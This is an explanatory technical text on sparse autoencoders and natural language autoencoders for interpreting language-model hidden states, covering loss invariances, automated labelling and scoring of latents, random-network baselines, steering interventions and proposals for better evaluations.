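The loss depends on the hidden states, the autoencoder's parameters and λ. Text affects training only through the hidden states the language model computes from it. If someone attached the wrong sentence to every hidden state, training with the same random seed and batches would produce the same dictionary. The country latent would seem to fire on unrelated words, so nobody could label it, but its directions and activations would not change.

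The loss also stays the same if all the vectors rotate together. Let R be a rotation of the whole space, and replace x, b and every encoder and decoder direction with its rotated version. Rotations preserve dot products and lengths, so

Rwᵢ · (Rx − Rb) = wᵢ · (x − b) and ‖Rx − Rx̂‖ = ‖x − x̂‖

where wᵢ is the encoder direction of latent i. Every activation, the error and the penalty are therefore unchanged. Take the quarter turn that changes the first two entries of a vector from (p, q) to (−q, p). The hidden state for "Canada" goes from (4, 3, 1.6, 1.8) to (−3, 4, 1.6, 1.8), b becomes (−1, 1, 1, 1), and the country direction becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). The dot product for the country latent is still 3, and the total loss is still 2.28.

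TopK and JumpReLU start from the same dot products, so the argument covers them too. It applies to the loss but not to a particular training run, because Adam's step sizes depend on individual gradient entries. Training on rotated data may therefore end at a different dictionary with a similar loss, as training with a new seed does.

The numbering of the latents is arbitrary as well. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) points out that reordering the latents, along with their directions and constants, leaves the reconstruction the same. Matryoshka training is a partial exception because its prefixes depend on the order, but which latents come early depends on how well they reconstruct. End-to-end training also uses the model's predictions, which are probabilities for numbered tokens, and renumbering the tokens consistently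 would not change the loss.

By contrast, changing the statistics of the hidden states changes the dictionary. In the earlier two-dimensional example with feature directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), shuffling the hidden states' second entries among the tokens preserves each entry's average and spread. But it scatters the points that lay along (0.6, 0.8), so a latent in that direction no longer reduces the loss much.

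Sparse patterns in hidden states can match concepts because most concepts are absent from most text, and a model has to distinguish contexts that have different continuations. If training leads the model to add the same vector to its hidden state whenever Canada comes up, that vector is a rare, recurring pattern, so the autoencoder can lower its loss by using a latent for it. The autoencoder can find this pattern, but it isn't given the concept's name.

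### How latents get their labels

A dictionary with millions of latents is too large for people to label by hand. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and researchers soon applied the same approach to latents. It has four steps:

1. Run the language model and the autoencoder on a large body of text and record where each latent fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens.
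2. Show a language model, the explainer, short excerpts with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. The explainer writes a brief description.
3. Give a second model, the scorer, the description and some new excerpts, and ask it to predict where the latent fires.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The scorer's task varies. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In detection, it picks out the excerpts that activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens match the description. For example, if the description is "the tight end position in American football", the scorer should accept an excerpt with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" marked.

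These scores only partly agree. Across 600 scores, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.70 between simulation and fuzzing, and 0.44 between simulation and detection. The choice of excerpts given to the explainer also affects the description. Descriptions based only on the strongest examples are precise but often fail on weaker activations, while those based on the whole range may be too broad to be useful.

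Descriptions of rare latents are also hard to test. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of test passages may contain neither, and then the test can't show whether a description of the latent is right.

A description can score well and still often be wrong about when a neuron activates. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked the 0.6% of GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 had supposedly explained well. Only 64% of the activations that the descriptions predicted occurred, and the descriptions missed half of those that did occur. Paulo and colleagues found that latents scored far higher than neurons, although later studies of newer models make a stronger case for neurons.

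### How far to trust a score

Small choices in this procedure can affect scores more than the autoencoder's design does. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the descriptions, and compared the effects with those of changing the design. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly stable, but for every measure except fuzzing, the ten best latents under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance. Detection was the most stable measure overall, and fuzzing was the least reliable.

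A latent's score can reasonably vary between kinds of text, since a latent for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia than on code, but this doesn't justify variation between random samples of the same text.

Test items can also give away the answer. In December 2026, Chen examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents (*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, 2026). Correct items had 1.9 marked tokens on average and incorrect ones 3.6, because the software used different rules to mark them. A rule that only counts marks, given the number used for incorrect items, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. A similar rule without that number still scored 0.902 on 500 new latents, compared with 0.844 for the models, but its advantage was unclear on Gemma.

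Chen found no sign that the scorers followed the count, and removing the cue did not change the score of the one scorer tested. But a rule that ignores the description can get the same score, so a score of 0.84 is weak evidence that the description is good. In a simulation test on 49 latents without these cues, the average correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore do contain information about when the latents fire, though less than the usual scores suggest.

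### Random transformers

A good description shows at most that a latent fires on recognizable text. Templeton and colleagues call the loss only a proxy for their goal of finding interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour. They separate two claims about a latent. The first is that its concept is present when it fires, which is all that labelling scores test. The second is that changing its activation changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way.

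They can't establish that the network learned the concept either. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with new random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
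- the same, but with the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input
- the model as it was before any training
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote and scored descriptions of 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder. Fuzzing scores for the random models were close to those for the trained model, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random models was larger at the smallest sizes, which fits an earlier Anthropic result that these scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers.

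The likely reason is that text is already sparse, and a random network preserves much of that structure. If an input is a sum a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, multiplying it by any matrix W gives

W(a₁d₁ + a₂d₂) = a₁(Wd₁) + a₂(Wd₂)

The directions change, but the same few multipliers describe the result, so a random network still gives the word "short" a consistent pattern that an autoencoder can find. The control removes this consistency by giving the same word a different vector each time. In toy experiments, random MLPs also made their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving the inputs' existing sparsity or adding to it matters more in transformers.

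The latents did differ in how abstract they were. For each latent, Heap and colleagues measured how widely its activation spreads over different tokens, using entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here pⱼ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token j. A latent that fires only on "short" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone does not indicate abstraction, since the noise control had the highest values, but high entropy together with a good description is more informative.

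Heap and colleagues' result is what the invariance argument would predict. Training an autoencoder finds sparse structure in vectors regardless of its source, and in a random network that structure comes from the text. They do not claim that autoencoders miss what trained models have learned.

### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, who used artificial data to show that autoencoders can reconstruct well while missing most features, also ran the complementary test. They kept the language model intact and held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. One baseline freezes the decoder directions, and another freezes the encoder directions. The third, the soft-frozen decoder, requires each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

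BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, gave these results:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing here uses only the best latent, and chance is 0.5. Causal editing replaces some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the edit succeeds, the model places Paris in Japan but still writes that people there speak French. On a detection test of interpretability, the best baseline scored 0.87 and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90.

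The headline comparisons of 0.69 with 0.72 for probing and 0.73 with 0.72 for editing use different baselines. No single frozen version matched full training on every measure. With three seeds per version, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. With so few seeds, a non-significant difference is not evidence that two versions are equal.

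The baselines are also only partly random. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent fires, which is all that probing and labelling scores test. When the minimum similarity is 0.8, each decoder direction can be 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular one, so training can still change it substantially. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, which reduces the perpendicular part to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681, but the probing score fell to 0.637.

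The frozen encoder is a harder test for labelling, because random directions largely determine when its latents fire. About 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7 on interpretability. With tens of thousands of random directions, some will match a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. The tests show a benefit from learning, but it is small compared with the scores. In probing, for example, learned decoder directions score 0.72 and random ones score 0.69.

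### What interventions add

Intervening on a latent means changing its activation while the model runs and measuring the effect on the output. This provides information that the autoencoder's ordinary loss lacks. Rotating the hidden states together with the autoencoder leaves that loss unchanged, but it would ruin the model's predictions unless the weights applied to those states were also rotated.

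The two common interventions are ablation and steering. Ablation sets a latent to zero. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) keeps the reconstruction error in place during ablation, so that only the latent's contribution is removed. For "Canada", ablating the country latent subtracts 2.8 × (1, 0, 0, 0) from a hidden state that contained 3 units of country, so the 0.2 lost to shrinkage remains. Steering along the decoder direction also works on text where the latent would not fire.

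Paulo and colleagues turned steering into a score for descriptions:

score = average of [log p(description | steered text) − log p(description | ordinary text)]

The probabilities come from a language model that reads the generated text. If steering makes the model write about reputations, the description "words about reputation" becomes more likely and the score rises. Strong steering can make any output repetitive and easy to describe, so the method compares interventions that change the steered model's predictions by the same amount. On Gemma 2 9B, latents scored higher than random directions. Some latents with poor descriptions of their inputs had clear effects on the output, including one that promotes words about reputation.

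Other latents have a clear description that does not match their effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) steered with latents whose strongest examples were an AI's disclaimers about itself. As the steering strength changed, the output shifted to a contemplative voice in a Qwen model and to a collective "we" in Gemma. The label described the texts that activate the latents but did not predict the effect of steering with them. On all three models tested, steering with these latents also worsened performance on unrelated tasks, while random directions of matched size did not, so the damage is specific to these directions.

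Effects can also depend on the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering sometimes pushed the output in the opposite direction from the one intended. A null result can also be misleading. In one of Bal's toy models, the matching latent pointed opposite to its feature, and steering with the wrong sign had exactly zero effect because the model's output ReLU cut off the change.

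A successful intervention shows that the model responds to a direction, but not that the model itself uses the direction as a unit, as the soft-frozen decoder's editing score illustrates. The evidence that it does is stronger when the effect is specific, matches the description and disappears without the relevant component, as it did when Chanin and colleagues removed the letter direction from the "short" latent.

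### Proposals for better tests

Several 2026 papers propose ways to make scores easier to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues offer their frozen autoencoders as a minimum standard for new designs, and Heap and colleagues recommend routine tests on random networks. Chen would count a score as evidence about a description only if it beats every rule that ignores the description and the score for a shuffled description does not. van der Ben and colleagues provide a stability check and a list of settings that every paper should report. In an audit of SAEBench, Chanin advises against using two of its measures, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal.

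Zhang and Wang object to averages that weight every latent equally. They measure a latent's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input. In the "Canada" code (2.8, 1.8, 0.8), the country latent has a dominance of 2.8/5.4, or 52%. Across hundreds of autoencoders, the ten latents that fire most often typically supplied 7.8% of the activation, and in some cases over 30%. The most dominant latents were harder to interpret and more redundant, so an average over all latents overstates how readable a dictionary is to someone explaining a particular output. Zhang and Wang regard their criteria as necessary but not sufficient for causal use.

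*From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that interprets both the texts that activate a latent and the latent's effects on the output. The paper counts a success only if a single interpretation passes all three of its criteria.

Human annotations can also supply the meaning the objective lacks. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used annotated images of birds and everyday scenes to evaluate autoencoders for two vision models. One of its measures, TAPAScore, fell almost to zero for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, but an existing measure rated the untrained autoencoder above the trained ones. Such tests need a list of concepts in advance, so they can't judge a latent that represents something nobody annotated.

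### A bottleneck made of language

Another way to get readable codes is to write them in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the language model they study. One, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state in place of a token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector. Training minimizes the squared distance between this vector and the original hidden state.

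This loss doesn't require the description to be meaningful either. The verbalizer could swap the words "mouse" and "rabbit" everywhere, and the reconstructor could undo the swap without losing accuracy. Renumbering the latents of a sparse autoencoder is the same kind of change. The two models could in principle develop a code that no person can read.

The verbalizer's language gets its readability from the initial training and a KL penalty that later helps preserve it, not from the reconstruction error. In the initial training, both models learn from hidden states paired with summaries of the text so far, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. Explained variance is about 0.3–0.4 after this stage. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that reconstruct well, which raises explained variance to 0.6–0.8. The descriptions also became more informative about known facts, such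 as a user's occupation, although some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions for a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

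The team also edited descriptions to test whether their content affects the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its hidden state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed a hidden state from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. This worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" becoming the most common endings. The edit might only have promoted the word "mouse", so the team ran a second experiment in which the edit didn't name the answer. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, and was more effective than adding a random vector.

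Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders can mislead in different ways. A sparse autoencoder's latent fires on many texts, so a reader can check its label against all of them. A natural language autoencoder's verbalizer writes a new description for each hidden state, and the description may be fluent but include details that the state does not contain. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. False claims about the text were common and did not become rarer with training, although broad themes were more reliable than details. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.
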